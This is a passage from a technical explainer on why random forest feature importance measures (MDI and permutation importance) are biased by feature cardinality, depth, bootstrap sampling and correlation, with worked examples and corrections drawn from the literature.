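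In another version, only the binary feature was informative. The probability of the positive class was 0.3 at one of its levels and 0.7 at the other, an odds ratio of 5.4. Gini importance still did not single it out, and the feature's mean score was only slightly higher than in the null case. The useless features also made the predictions worse. The forest misclassified 40.3% of new cases, whereas a rule based on the binary feature alone would misclassify 30%.

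The problem arises when a dataset contains different kinds of features. Strobl and colleagues note that it does not affect datasets in which all features are continuous, as in most gene expression studies, or all have the same number of categories. Clinical datasets usually mix laboratory values with features such as sex and smoking, as in the polyp study.

### More thresholds give more chances of a lucky split

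A two-level feature can split a node in only one way, while a four-level feature can split it in seven. Suppose each split on a useless feature has a 5% chance of looking good. If the seven splits were independent, at least one would look good 30% of the time. The splits overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the four-level feature still has an advantage because of this multiple testing problem.

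The advantage can be large. In a node of 120 cases, half of them positive, an even split on a useless binary feature lowers the Gini index by about 0.004 on average. A useless feature with 20 levels has about six cases per level, and by chance some levels have five positive cases and others only one. Sending the levels with many positive cases to one side lowers the index by roughly 0.05, about twelve times as much. Trees therefore split on such a feature more often, including near the root, where nodes are large and count most towards MDI.

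MDI also depends on how often each of a feature's values occurs. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, simulated ten useless genetic features that differed only in the frequency of the gene's rarer variant, from 5% to 50%. MDI rose with that frequency, presumably because small nodes often contain no case with a rare variant and so cannot be split on that feature.

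### The same cases choose the split and score it

A lucky split would not repeat its success on new cases, but MDI does not test it on any.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, rewrote the MDI formula to make this reuse of the training cases explicit. Each split on a feature raises or lowers the predicted share of positive cases for every case that passes through it. The sum of these changes is the feature's contribution to that case's prediction. Li and colleagues proved that a feature's MDI in one tree equals the average, over the training cases, of its contribution times the outcome (1 or 0). Because the contributions average to zero, this is the covariance between contribution and outcome. If impurity is measured with the Gini index for two classes, MDI is twice this covariance.

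In the small tree grown on 100 patients, 28 of the 30 older patients with fever were ill, and so were 12 of the 20 younger ones. The age split changes the predicted share of ill patients from 80% to 93.3% for the older group and 60% for the younger group, so age contributes +0.133 or −0.2. Summing these contributions over only the ill patients gives 28 × 0.133 − 12 × 0.2 = 1.33. Dividing by 100 patients and doubling gives 0.027, the MDI of age. Among the new patients, 24 of 30 older and 16 of 20 younger ones were ill. With the same contributions, the sum is now 24 × 0.133 − 16 × 0.2 = 0.

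### Bootstrap samples exaggerate chance associations

A standard forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, in which some cases appear more than once. Strobl and colleagues tested how this affects the association between useless categorical features and the class. In the original samples, the p-values of a chi-squared test were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In the bootstrap samples, they shifted towards 0, especially for features with many levels.

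This happens because the original sample already contains a small chance association, and resampling adds another of about the same size. The test statistic is then about twice as large as expected under the null hypothesis. With enough cases per category, a test at the 5% level would be significant in about 17% of bootstrap samples for a useless binary feature and in about 72% for a useless feature with 20 categories. More data would not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with the dataset. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement removes the effect.

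In ordinary forests, the advantage of having more possible splits is much stronger than the bootstrap effect. Strobl and colleagues could see the bootstrap effect clearly only in a forest that used an unbiased method to select splitting features.

### Deep trees hand out the noise

The bias grows with the depth of the trees. A split cannot increase the average impurity of the training cases, so further splits can only add to a feature's MDI. Once every leaf is pure, the features' MDI scores add up to the impurity of the root, even if all the features are useless.

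This explains much of the failure in Strobl's simulation. The Gini index at the root is about 0.5, and a split on the informative binary feature removes about 0.08 of it. The remaining 0.42 is chance variation that no feature can predict, but a fully grown tree removes it too. If the tree splits on the binary feature first, it can't use that feature again, so the four uninformative features get credit for all of the 0.42.

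Li and colleagues derived a limit on the total score of the useless features. In expectation, it is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

Here n is the number of cases, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of cases in a leaf, and C a constant. The proof treats each node as a box in the space of feature values. A tree of depth d can use at most (np)^d boxes, and the largest of many chance decreases grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes, which is at most d × log(np). This is divided by m because chance differences are larger in small groups. If all features are categorical with a limited number of levels, log(np) becomes log(p), because more cases do not add more thresholds.

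The theorem requires the useless features to be independent of the useful ones, and it applies to samples drawn without replacement. Since C is unknown, researchers can't use the formula to calculate the bias in their own data. But it does show that raising the minimum leaf size from 1 case to 50 lowers the limit by a factor of at least 50. In a simulation with 200 cases, the scores of the useless features did drop sharply over this range. Li and colleagues expect the bias to be very small when leaves hold more than about √n cases, or 32 cases in a dataset of 1,000.

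Limiting tree depth alone does not reliably remove this bias. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, simulated 1,000 cases with ten features, of which only one, a binary feature, was informative, and only weakly. MDI ranked that feature last in all 100 repetitions with trees of depth 10, and gave it an average rank of only 4.1 with trees of depth 3.

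### Why more data does not remove the bias

Li and Melikechi proved in September 2026 that the preference for continuous features persists however large the dataset is. If no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split is on a continuous feature approaches 1 as the number of cases n grows. The largest impurity decrease from a useless categorical feature shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the largest decrease from a useless continuous feature shrinks slightly more slowly because every new case adds a possible threshold.

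For trees of limited depth that split only large nodes, the continuous features' combined share of the normalised MDI approaches 100%, even though all the raw scores approach zero. A bar chart of normalised scores would show the continuous features as the only important ones, without showing that their raw scores are close to zero.

The proof covers trees that consider every feature at every node and use the same cases, so it does not strictly apply to random forests. A forest sometimes draws only categorical features as candidates at a node and then has to split on one of them. Li and Melikechi rely on experiments to show that forests have the same bias.

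They also studied an outcome that depends on both kinds of feature:

Y = X + Z + noise

X is continuous and normally distributed, Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X, Z and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. X and Z should therefore count as equally important. The tree splits on Z first because this reduces the variance by 1, while the best single split on X reduces it by only 0.64. Z is then constant within each branch, so a fully grown tree can only remove the remaining variance by splitting on X. X is therefore credited with the variance of the noise as well as its own, and the normalised scores approach 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Z.

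The size of the error depends on how noisy the outcome is. If the noise had a variance of 4, X would get 5/6 of the total. Scornet warns against computing MDI from fully grown trees for the same reason. Clinical outcomes are usually noisy, since patients with the same measurements often fare differently.

### Tumour stage in bladder cancer

Li and Melikechi began this work after noticing that random forests often ranked tumour stage below dozens or hundreds of other features. Stage describes how much cancer there is and how far it has spread, and doctors have long used it to predict survival. Their main example uses data from 306 patients with bladder cancer, of whom 114 died within 18 months. The 425 features were 423 continuous measurements of microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), the patient's age, and tumour stage, which had three levels.

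When stage is coded as a number, a tree can split on it at no more than two thresholds, compared with up to 305 for a microRNA measurement. With scikit-learn's default settings, stage is one of the 20 candidate features at only about one node in 20. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, its median importance rank was 36, and the middle half of the ranks ran from 15 to 67.

Li and Melikechi then added a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to each patient's stage. These numbers are too small to mix up the stages, but they make all the values distinct, so stage has as many thresholds as a microRNA measurement. The median rank of stage rose to 1, and it came first under nearly every seed.

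Nobody knows the true ranking of features in these data. The medical evidence supports a high rank for stage but not necessarily first place, and rank 36 is still in the top tenth of 425 features. But a researcher who kept only the 20 highest-ranked features for further study would usually have discarded stage, and discarding it would be hard to defend.

### Corrections to the trees, the scores and the data

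Strobl and colleagues recommend conditional inference forests, which test every candidate feature for association with the class at each node and split on the one with the smallest p-value. The test adjusts for the number of levels, so having more possible splits gives a feature no advantage. Drawing the samples without replacement also removes the bootstrap effect. These forests do not use the Gini index, so researchers have to score the features by permutation importance instead of MDI.

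In Strobl's simulation, this conditional inference forest misclassified 33.8% of new cases, compared with 40.3% for the standard forest. However, it is much slower. With 1,000 cases and 50 features, Li and Melikechi needed 363 seconds for a conditional inference forest and 1.2 seconds for a standard one. A conditional inference forest is also a different classifier, so its scores do not explain a standard forest that a hospital already uses.

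Other corrections keep the trees but score their splits on out-of-bag cases. Li and colleagues calculate the covariance between contribution and outcome on those cases instead of the training cases. Zhou and Hooker replace a node's Gini index with the probability that a random training case and a random out-of-bag case in that node belong to different classes. They prove that a feature's expected score is then zero if the feature is unrelated to the class in every region that a tree could form. Both methods give the age split a score of exactly zero when the new patients are used as out-of-bag cases.

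Recalculating the ordinary Gini decrease on the out-of-bag cases is simpler but does not work, because the formula squares the difference in illness rates and so ignores its direction. Suppose that in the fever group, 25 of the 30 older new patients and 15 of the 20 younger ones are ill. The ordinary decrease is then 0.003. If the numbers are 23 and 17, younger patients are ill more often, but the decrease is still 0.003. Both corrected methods give +0.013 in the first example and −0.013 in the second, so such errors cancel out over many splits.

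Zhou and Hooker tested their correction on American census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They added a column of random numbers, which MDI ranked third out of 14 features. Their corrected score for the column was close to zero.

Nembrini and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. Their forest can split on each feature or on a shuffled copy of it, which has the same values but no relation to the class. Impurity decreases from the original count as positive and those from the copy as negative. For useless features, the corrected scores were symmetric around zero. On genetic data from 364 people with about 380,000 features, the method took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for ordinary MDI and almost 6 hours for permutation importance. However, splits on shuffled copies may make the predictions less accurate, so Nembrini and colleagues advise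 growing a separate forest for prediction.

Li and Melikechi's noise changes only the data, so their method works with any software. The noise hardly affected accuracy. Across 33 benchmark datasets, the median ratio of the forest's error with noise to its error without it was 1.00. In a further test, they added a shuffled copy of every feature and used a selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries to about 10% of the selected features. On thyroid data with 25 shuffled copies, the procedure selected an average of 9.8 copies with standard MDI and 0.2 with the noise. But with the noise, it also dropped two clinically informative features, whether the patient was taking the thyroid hormone thyroxine and whether hypothyroidism was suspected.

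Adding noise equalises the bias across features but does not remove it. In the example with X and Z, both scores become 1/2, because the two features now share the noise variance equally. Useless features still score above zero. If a feature's levels have no natural order, as with blood groups, coding them as numbers also imposes an arbitrary one.

### Permutation importance and shuffled copies

Permutation importance avoids part of the problem because it measures accuracy on out-of-bag cases. In Strobl's null case, its mean was close to zero for all five features, but its scores varied much more across datasets for the feature with 20 levels than for the binary one. Features that a forest uses often and near the root affect the predictions of more cases, so shuffling them can change accuracy more in either direction. As a result, a useless feature with 20 levels may well rank first in the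 one dataset a researcher has.

The table shows how often the informative binary feature had the highest permutation importance in Strobl's simulation. Choosing a feature at random would pick the informative one 20% of the time.

| Probability of the positive class at the two levels | Standard forest | Conditional inference forest, sampling without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 19.4% | 37.0% |
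| 0.40 and 0.60 | 41.3% | 72.9% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 70.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 92.8% | 99.4% |

*ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) deals with the unequal variation by comparing each feature with its own shuffled copy. It adds copies of all the features to the dataset, grows a forest, and repeats this many times with new shuffles. A feature's p-value depends on how often a copy's permutation importance exceeds the feature's median importance. The default version pools the copies' importances after rescaling them to remove differences in average and spread. A feature with 20 levels therefore has to score higher than a useless feature with 20 levels typically would.

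On 100 datasets with Strobl's design, ShadowVIMP detected the binary feature in 96% and wrongly selected a useless feature 3.8% of the time. Boruta, an older method, compares every feature with the highest-scoring copy of any feature. It detected the binary feature in 47% of the datasets, probably because the copy with 20 levels often scored higher than the binary feature. ShadowVIMP's default procedure grows 1,150 forests, each with 10,000 trees in these tests, and took about five minutes on a dataset with ten features. ShadowVIMP corrects permutation importance, not MDI, and its main result is a decision about which features are informative.

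Even permutation importance can fail to average zero for useless features, depending on the software settings. Müller and colleagues warn about an option in the popular R package ranger that sorts the levels of a categorical feature by their relation to the outcome before growing the forest. Because the sorting uses all the cases, including those that later serve as out-of-bag cases, useless features with many levels get a positive score on average.

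### Measured gains

Three simulations compare several of the corrections. Li and colleagues used 1,000 cases and 50 features with between 2 and 51 values each, and chose the five informative features from the ten with the fewest values. The AUC here is the probability that an informative feature scores higher than a useless one, so a value far below 0.5 means that useless features usually score higher than informative ones. Zhou and Hooker's column gives the average rank of the only informative feature among the ten, with trees of depth 10. Li and Melikechi simulated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, with five of each kind informative. Their column is for independent features with linear effects.

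| Method | AUC, features with 2 to 51 values | Average rank out of ten | AUC, continuous and binary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 10.0 | 0.80 |
| Gini decrease recalculated on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Covariance on out-of-bag cases | 0.76 | not tested | not tested |
| Zhou and Hooker's Gini index | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| Gini importance corrected by shuffled copies | 0.56 | 1.9 | not tested |
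| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.92 |
| Added noise | not tested | not tested | 0.94 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |

All the proper corrections are clearly better than MDI, but their ranking is less certain, because the best result in each of these columns belongs to the method the researchers were proposing. This is common. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 studies of related methods that select features before any classifier is trained. On average, the newly proposed methods beat all their competitors on 78% of the datasets reported.

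The results also depend on the simulation's settings. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* repeats the design with 50 features but gives the trees three candidate features per node instead of ten. With three, the AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.68 for the method based on shuffled copies and from 0.49 to 0.65 for permutation importance. A small-sample adjustment to Zhou and Hooker's index raises its AUC from 0.78 to 0.92. On the bladder cancer data, the conditional inference forest gave tumour stage a median rank of 40.5, slightly worse than the standard forest, while Zhou and Hooker's method gave it 2.5.

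Scoring on out-of-bag cases seems the best choice for an existing forest, because it leaves the classifier unchanged and gives useless features an average score near zero. Adding noise is easier when the forest hasn't been trained yet. An easy check for any method is to add a column of random numbers, as Zhou and Hooker did, and distrust every feature that ranks near or below it.

A single ranking from any of these methods is still uncertain. Zhou and Hooker found that their corrected scores for useless features still varied more when the features were continuous or had many categories. The tests also mostly measure whether informative features rank above useless ones, rather than whether the informative features are in the right order, which Li and colleagues list as an open question.

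The corrections remove only the importance that a feature gains by chance. If a hospital numbers its patients in order of admission and survival has improved over the years, the patient number predicts survival, so its corrected score should be above zero.

Correlation between features is a separate problem. The limit that Li and colleagues derived assumes that useless features are independent of the useful ones, and Nembrini and colleagues warn that correlations may influence every importance measure they compared, including their own. ShadowVIMP shuffles whole rows, so its shuffled copies keep the correlations between the original features. This protects against selecting useless features merely because they are correlated with each other, but it does not determine how to divide importance among correlated features that carry the same information.

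## Correlated and interacting features in a random forest

Correlation between features distorts mean decrease in impurity (MDI) in both directions. Features that carry the same information split the importance, so each looks weaker than it is. A useless feature gains importance if it is correlated with a useful one.

The first effect is clearest with exact copies. Suppose one feature has an MDI of 0.30, an unrelated feature has 0.10, and a researcher adds four exact copies of the first. All five identical columns offer the same splits, so chance determines which one a tree uses, and after a split on one, splitting on another at the same threshold adds nothing. If the total stays at 0.30, each column averages 0.06 and ranks below the unrelated feature. The total may rise somewhat, because at least one of the five columns is available at more nodes than the original feature was alone. If there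 were 16 features at first and each node considers four at random, the original is a candidate at 25% of nodes. Adding the copies brings the number of features to 20, and at least one of the five identical columns is then a candidate at 72% of nodes.

### How the number of candidates shifts the balance

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) describes two yes/no features that agree in 80% of cases and an outcome that always equals the first. The second feature adds no information once the first is known. Splitting on the first feature removes the whole Gini impurity of 0.5. If the first feature is not among the candidates, the tree splits on the second, which removes 0.18, and a later split on the first removes the remaining 0.32. The table shows the average scores for this example and two variants with higher agreement, assuming unlimited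 data.

| Agreement between the features | MDI with one random candidate per node | MDI with both as candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 and 0.09 | 0.50 and 0 |
| 99% | 0.26 and 0.24 | 0.50 and 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

When two features are similar, a random forest can assign one of them importance that belongs to the other, so one score rises by exactly as much as the other falls. A useless feature can score nearly as high as the feature it resembles if only one feature is a candidate for the split at each node. When both features are candidates at every node, one that predicts almost as well as the other can score zero, an effect called masking.

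*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) reports that, in theory, masking never affects a feature that adds information beyond all the others. Among features whose information others also carry, raising the number of candidates at each split can only reduce how many the forest finds. Adding irrelevant features has the opposite effect, because the best feature is then less often among the candidates. The scores of two correlated features therefore depend partly on how many unrelated columns the dataset contains. Louppe notes that bootstrap samples also weaken masking, since either of two similar features may be slightly better in a given sample.

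*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) studied these effects in simulated data with a numeric outcome and twelve features. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. The coefficients were 5, 5, 2 and 0 for the correlated features, −5, −5, −2 and 0 for the next four, and 0 for the last four.

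Feature 4 has no effect of its own, but a one-unit rise in it goes with an average rise of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 in the outcome. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) reports a calculated correlation of about 0.79 between feature 4 and the outcome, compared with −0.36 for features 5 and 6, which do affect the outcome. A tree considers one feature at a time, so feature 4 is the better choice for a first split unless feature 1, 2 or 3 is also a candidate. Strobl and colleagues found that trees with several candidates per node split first on features 3 and 4 more often than on features 5 and 6.

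This advantage shrinks further down the tree, because the tree has often already split on feature 1 or 2. Nicodemus and colleagues counted all splits in forests with three or eight candidate features per node and found that features 5 and 6 were chosen slightly more often, since the correlated features competed with each other. When they set all coefficients to zero, the forests chose uncorrelated features more often even at the first split. A correlated feature therefore has an advantage only if its group contains a predictive feature. That advantage still affects MDI, because early splits contribute most to it.

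### Useless features in first place

Considering more candidate features at each node does not help if a useless feature is the best single predictor. Fröhlich and colleagues give an example with five features and 1,000 cases, in which the outcome is the sum of the first two features plus noise. The correlation between these two useful features is either 0.8 or 0.5, and every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the useful features had the highest average MDI when their correlation was 0.8, but all three useless features scored higher than both of them when it was 0.5.

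This happens because each useless feature is correlated with both parts of the sum. In the uneven case, its covariance with the outcome is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while a useful feature's is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The corresponding correlations are 0.80 and 0.75. In the even case, a useful feature's covariance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is still higher than a useless feature's.

Correlation can also hide a useful feature. In another of their examples, the outcome rises by 5 if the first of two yes/no features is present and falls by 3 if the second is. The features agree in 80% of cases. The average outcome is then 1 whether or not the second feature is present, so splitting on that feature first would not reduce the variance.

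### Two valid trees with different scores

Scornet proves that the MDI of a single correlated feature is not well defined, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the outcome x₁ + x₂ + αx₃ plus noise, where all features range from 0 to 1 and x₃ is independent of the other two. In the simplest correlated case, x₁ and x₂ are always on the same side of 0.5 but are otherwise independent, so their correlation is 0.75.

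Splitting x₁ at 0.5 also separates low from high values of x₂, so it reduces the variance by 0.25. The best split on x₃ reduces it by α²/16, where α is the coefficient of x₃. A tree with all features as candidates therefore splits on x₃ first only if α is above 2, twice the coefficient of x₁.

If α is 1, the three features have equal effects. The first split can be on x₁ or x₂ equally well. Whichever feature the tree uses first gets 0.25 from that split, and x₁ and x₂ each get 0.021 from later splits.

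| Feature | MDI if x₁ comes first | MDI if x₂ comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| x₂ | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.146 |
| x₃ | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The two trees rank the features in opposite orders, although they divide the cases in the same way and make the same predictions. Only the combined importance of x₁ and x₂ is the same in both. Scornet therefore advises against using a single tree's importance and recommends averaging over many shallow trees. The average gives x₁ and x₂ equal importance, but both still score well above x₃. If x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of opposite sign, their effects would largely cancel, and each would have an average importance of only 0.021.

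### Interactions

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Scornet analyses an example in which the features are independent and the outcome is 4αx₁x₂ plus noise. Again, two trees are equally valid, one that splits first on x₁ and one that splits first on x₂. With α = 1, the feature used for the first split scores 0.36 and the other scores 0.42.

The feature split second scores higher because its effect varies. After the tree splits x₁ at 0.5, the effect of x₂ is three times as large in the upper half as in the lower half. A first split can capture only the square of a feature's average effect. The tree splits on x₂ separately in each half, so it captures the average of the two squared effects, which is larger. A feature's depth in the tree is therefore a poor measure of its importance when features interact. In this example, averaging over both trees gives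 each feature a score of 0.39.

A feature's MDI includes its contribution through interactions, but it doesn't show whether an interaction exists. In the earlier example of two coin tosses that determine the class only together, each toss has an MDI of 0.25. If the class instead depends on a single toss and the dataset contains that toss in two columns, each column also has an MDI of 0.25. A classifier needs both columns in the first case but only one in the second. In real data, the forest may also miss an interaction like that of the two tosses, because neither toss reduces impurity on its own and a split on an irrelevant feature can reduce it more by chance.

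### Reweighting the cases at each node

Fröhlich and colleagues propose local sample weighting, a correction that changes how the trees grow. At each node, the algorithm takes one candidate feature at a time and estimates how probable each case's value for that feature is, given the case's other features. It gives more weight to cases with improbable combinations, which makes the candidate roughly independent of the other features. It then compares the candidates' best splits in the reweighted samples. Epidemiologists use the same kind of weights to estimate the effect of a treatment that doctors gave mainly to certain patients.

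In the example with 80% agreement, each case where the two features differ gets a weight of 2.5, and each case where they agree gets 0.625. The weighted share of positive cases is then 50% at both values of the second feature, so splitting on it removes no impurity. Splitting on the first feature still separates the classes perfectly.

A larger simulation tested the method on 10 to 100 features and 500 or 5,000 cases. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with feature 3, which had no effect. Features 4 to 6 had correlations of 0.9, and the remaining features were independent. In each dataset, all features had the same distribution, so differences in cardinality did not affect the results. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for 5,000 cases, 100 features and little noise. A value of 1 means all useful features rank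 above all useless ones.

| The outcome depends on | Kind of features | Standard forest | With local sample weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features 1 and 2 | three values | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Sum of features 1 and 2 | continuous | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Sum of features 1, 2 and 4 | three values | 0.514 | 0.961 |
| Sum of features 1, 2 and 4 | continuous | 0.514 | 0.714 |
| Whether features 1 and 2 are both at least 0 | three values | 0.702 | 1.000 |
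| Whether features 1 and 2 are both at least 0 | continuous | 0.881 | 1.000 |

A value of 0.417 results when one useless feature, presumably feature 3, ranks first and the two useful ones rank second and third. The standard forest had this value with both 500 and 5,000 cases, so more data did not correct the order. When the outcome depended on only one feature from each correlated group, both methods ranked the features almost perfectly.

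The weighting reduced accuracy only slightly, lowering the share of variance explained on test data by at most 0.018. But it needs plenty of data, because few cases have improbable combinations. With 500 cases and three-valued features, the value for the sum of features 1 and 2 stayed at 0.417. The weights also cannot separate features that are exact copies of each other, because their values never differ. The tests of the forest used only simulated data with numeric outcomes. Like a conditional inference forest, the reweighted forest is a new classifier, so its scores do not explain an existing one.

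### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Permutation importance has both problems too. If a forest uses several similar features, shuffling one of them reduces accuracy only slightly because the others still carry the information. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing the features correlated with a given feature before measuring its importance. This restores the importance it shared with them, but it would also give a high score to a useless feature such as feature 4 in Strobl's simulation.

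Shuffling can also exaggerate importance, because it combines values that never occur together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In a hospital dataset, shuffling might create patients with very high creatinine but a normal value on a second kidney marker. The forest's training data contains no similar patients. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that a forest predicts poorly for such cases, which inflates the importance of correlated features. A linear model extrapolates along a straight line, so its permutation importance depends on the squared coefficients and not on the correlation.

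Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, simulated ten features, the first three of which had equal effects on the outcome. They raised the correlation between the first two and left the third uncorrelated. As the correlation rose, the first two features ranked higher in the forest's permutation importance.

They also tested a method that replaces a feature with a knockoff, an artificial version that keeps the correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the outcome. The two features fell in the ranking once their correlation passed 0.5. Liang and colleagues proved why this happens with two normally distributed features. Above a correlation of 0.5, a knockoff can no longer be independent of the original feature. When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, each feature's correlation with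 its own knockoff is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so replacing one with the other changes the predictions little.

### Shuffling only among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary shuffling, which removes a feature's link with the class but also its links with the other features. Removing either can lower accuracy. In their medical example, hospitals with many severe cases have more complications and more deaths, so the two rates are associated. The association disappears when researchers compare patients whose illness is equally severe. A measure that ignores severity would make the complication rate look important.

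Their conditional permutation importance keeps most of the correlation intact. For each tree, it works as follows:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Select the other features that are correlated with the feature of interest, for example those with a correlation of at least 0.2. Take every threshold at which the tree splits on them, and use these thresholds to divide all cases into the cells of a grid.
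3. Shuffle the feature of interest only among cases in the same cell, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The feature's importance is the average of these differences over all trees. In the kidney example, the method would swap creatinine values only between patients with similar results on the second kidney marker.

In the simulation with twelve features, features 1 and 2 had about the same conditional importance as features 5 and 6, whose coefficients are equally large. Features 3 and 4 scored lower than with unconditional importance, but still too high for their coefficients. Strobl and colleagues also applied both versions to data on 310 short protein fragments, where the task was to predict from 104 chemical features whether each fragment binds to a target. With conditional importance, a polarity feature correlated only with uninfluential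 features rose from rank 11 to rank 7, overtaking two features correlated with influential ones.

Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the simulation with larger trees and got a less favourable result. With three or eight candidates per node, conditional importance now rated features 5 and 6 above features 1 and 2, and their scores varied widely. The method was also so slow to run that they used only 500 of the 2,000 cases for it.

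*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that when many features are correlated, the grid's cells must be large to contain enough cases, so unrealistic combinations can still occur. When the cells are small, the shuffled values barely differ from the originals, and the method can greatly underestimate the importance of a feature that is highly correlated with others.

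### Leaving a feature out and refitting

LOCO (leave out covariates) avoids artificial cases altogether. An analyst retrains the classifier without the feature and measures how much the error rises. The same paper notes that conditional permutation also estimates this quantity. Refitting is slower, and *TRIP* (2025) warns that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many features. LOCO also measures what the feature adds to the data for this type of classifier, not how one particular forest uses it.

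For a linear model with squared error, LOCO equals the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023, *Feature Importance*). If two features have a correlation of 0.95, LOCO is less than a tenth of what it would be without the correlation. For an exact copy, it is zero. This is correct in that removing one copy does not worsen prediction, but a reader may wrongly conclude that neither copy matters.

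Some researchers recommend Shapley values for correlated features because they divide shared credit among the features. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt this approach because if only one of d identical features has an effect, all d get equal shares, as they do under MDI. They prefer to divide a feature's LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict, which gives the squared coefficient in a linear model. They also describe measures that remove the influence of correlation more thoroughly, but call this a "Faustian bargain" because such measures are harder to estimate and unreliable where data are sparse.

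LOCO can also distinguish copies from interactions, which MDI cannot do. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) adds the LOCO values of two features and subtracts the LOCO value of the pair. If the class depends on whether two coin tosses match, leaving out either toss or both raises the error rate from 0 to 0.5, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the class depends on a single toss recorded in two columns, leaving out one column does not change the error rate and leaving out both raises it to 0.5, so the score is −0.5. A positive score indicates an interaction, and a negative score indicates important features that can replace each other. The two effects could cancel out in a pair that is both correlated and interacting.

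A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 feature pairs, too many to refit a large model for each one. Little and colleagues instead train many small models on random subsets of cases and features. To leave out a pair, they average only the models trained without either feature.

### Scoring groups of features

Another solution is to score correlated features as a group. For MDI, an analyst can simply add up their scores. The five copies with 0.06 each total 0.30, which puts them back above the feature with 0.10. Scornet proves for numeric outcomes that this total converges to the variance the group explains, if the trees are not fully grown and the group is independent of the other features and does not interact with them. An analyst can also leave out the whole group and refit, or shuffle its features together so that values from the same case stay together.

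Liang and colleagues suggest keeping one feature from each group or combining each group's features into one. Both methods make the ranking easier to read without showing which feature in the group matters. The groups also depend on how much correlation the analyst requires to group features together. Summing MDI over a group also favors large groups, because the total includes the importance that each member gained by chance.

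### Whether the extra importance is an error

Strobl and colleagues treat the extra importance of correlated features as a bias, because it does not match the coefficients that generated the data. Nicodemus and colleagues, who include Strobl, reply that whether it is a bias depends on the task. In a search for disease genes, researchers measure many genetic variants along each chromosome, and variants close together are usually correlated. If one of them causes the disease, its neighbours also score highly, and this cluster of high scores can help locate the gene. A conditional measure would lower the neighbours' scores and, if they are near-copies of the causal variant, its score too. Nicodemus and colleagues accept that the conditional measure may be better for a small study that aims to separate influential features from those merely correlated with them.

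Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should benchmark importance measures against each other only if the measures address the same kind of relevance. This seems right, and it limits what the simulations can prove. Feature 4 should score zero if the goal is to identify what generated the outcome or how much worse a classifier would do without the feature. But if a clinic could measure only one of the twelve features, feature 4 would be nearly as good a choice as feature 1, the best one, because it explains about 61% of the variance in the outcome by itself, compared with 67% for feature 1.

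## What agreement or disagreement between two rankings shows

Many studies fit both a logistic regression and a random forest to the same data and treat features that rank high in both as confirmed. This approach has some merit because the two measures have different weaknesses. Units affect raw coefficients but not mean decrease in impurity (MDI). A useless feature with many distinct values can have an inflated MDI, but it is unlikely to get a large standardised coefficient unless the sample is small. If a feature ranks high in both, neither error is probably the reason. However, both models learn from the same records, so their agreement cannot reveal faults in them.

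### Agreement for a bad reason

In the study by Ramadan and colleagues, for example, the palliative care code stood out in both models because it leaks the outcome, and almost any other classifier would have relied on it too.

Confounded features and proxies produce the same kind of agreement. In the Mexican hospital data, arrival from the hospital's own clinic was important in both models, probably because it was a proxy for how ill the patients were.

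Two models can also agree on a chance pattern. If a useless feature happens to be associated with the class in a small sample, both will tend to use it. Testing the models on new patients from the same hospital would reveal this error but not a leak or a proxy, because the new records would contain those too.

### Disagreement without an error

The rankings can also differ when both are correct. Signs and units can cause this, because a list sorted by odds ratio depends on both and MDI on neither. Ranking features by the absolute value of the standardised coefficient removes these two differences. Two other causes remain:

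- **Nonlinear effects.** Suppose 25 of 100 patients have a low body temperature, 50 a normal one and 25 a high one, and the risk of death is 40% in the outer groups and 10% in the middle. If the temperatures are symmetric around the normal value, a logistic regression on temperature alone gives it a coefficient of zero. A tree can separate the three groups with two splits, which give temperature an MDI of 0.045.
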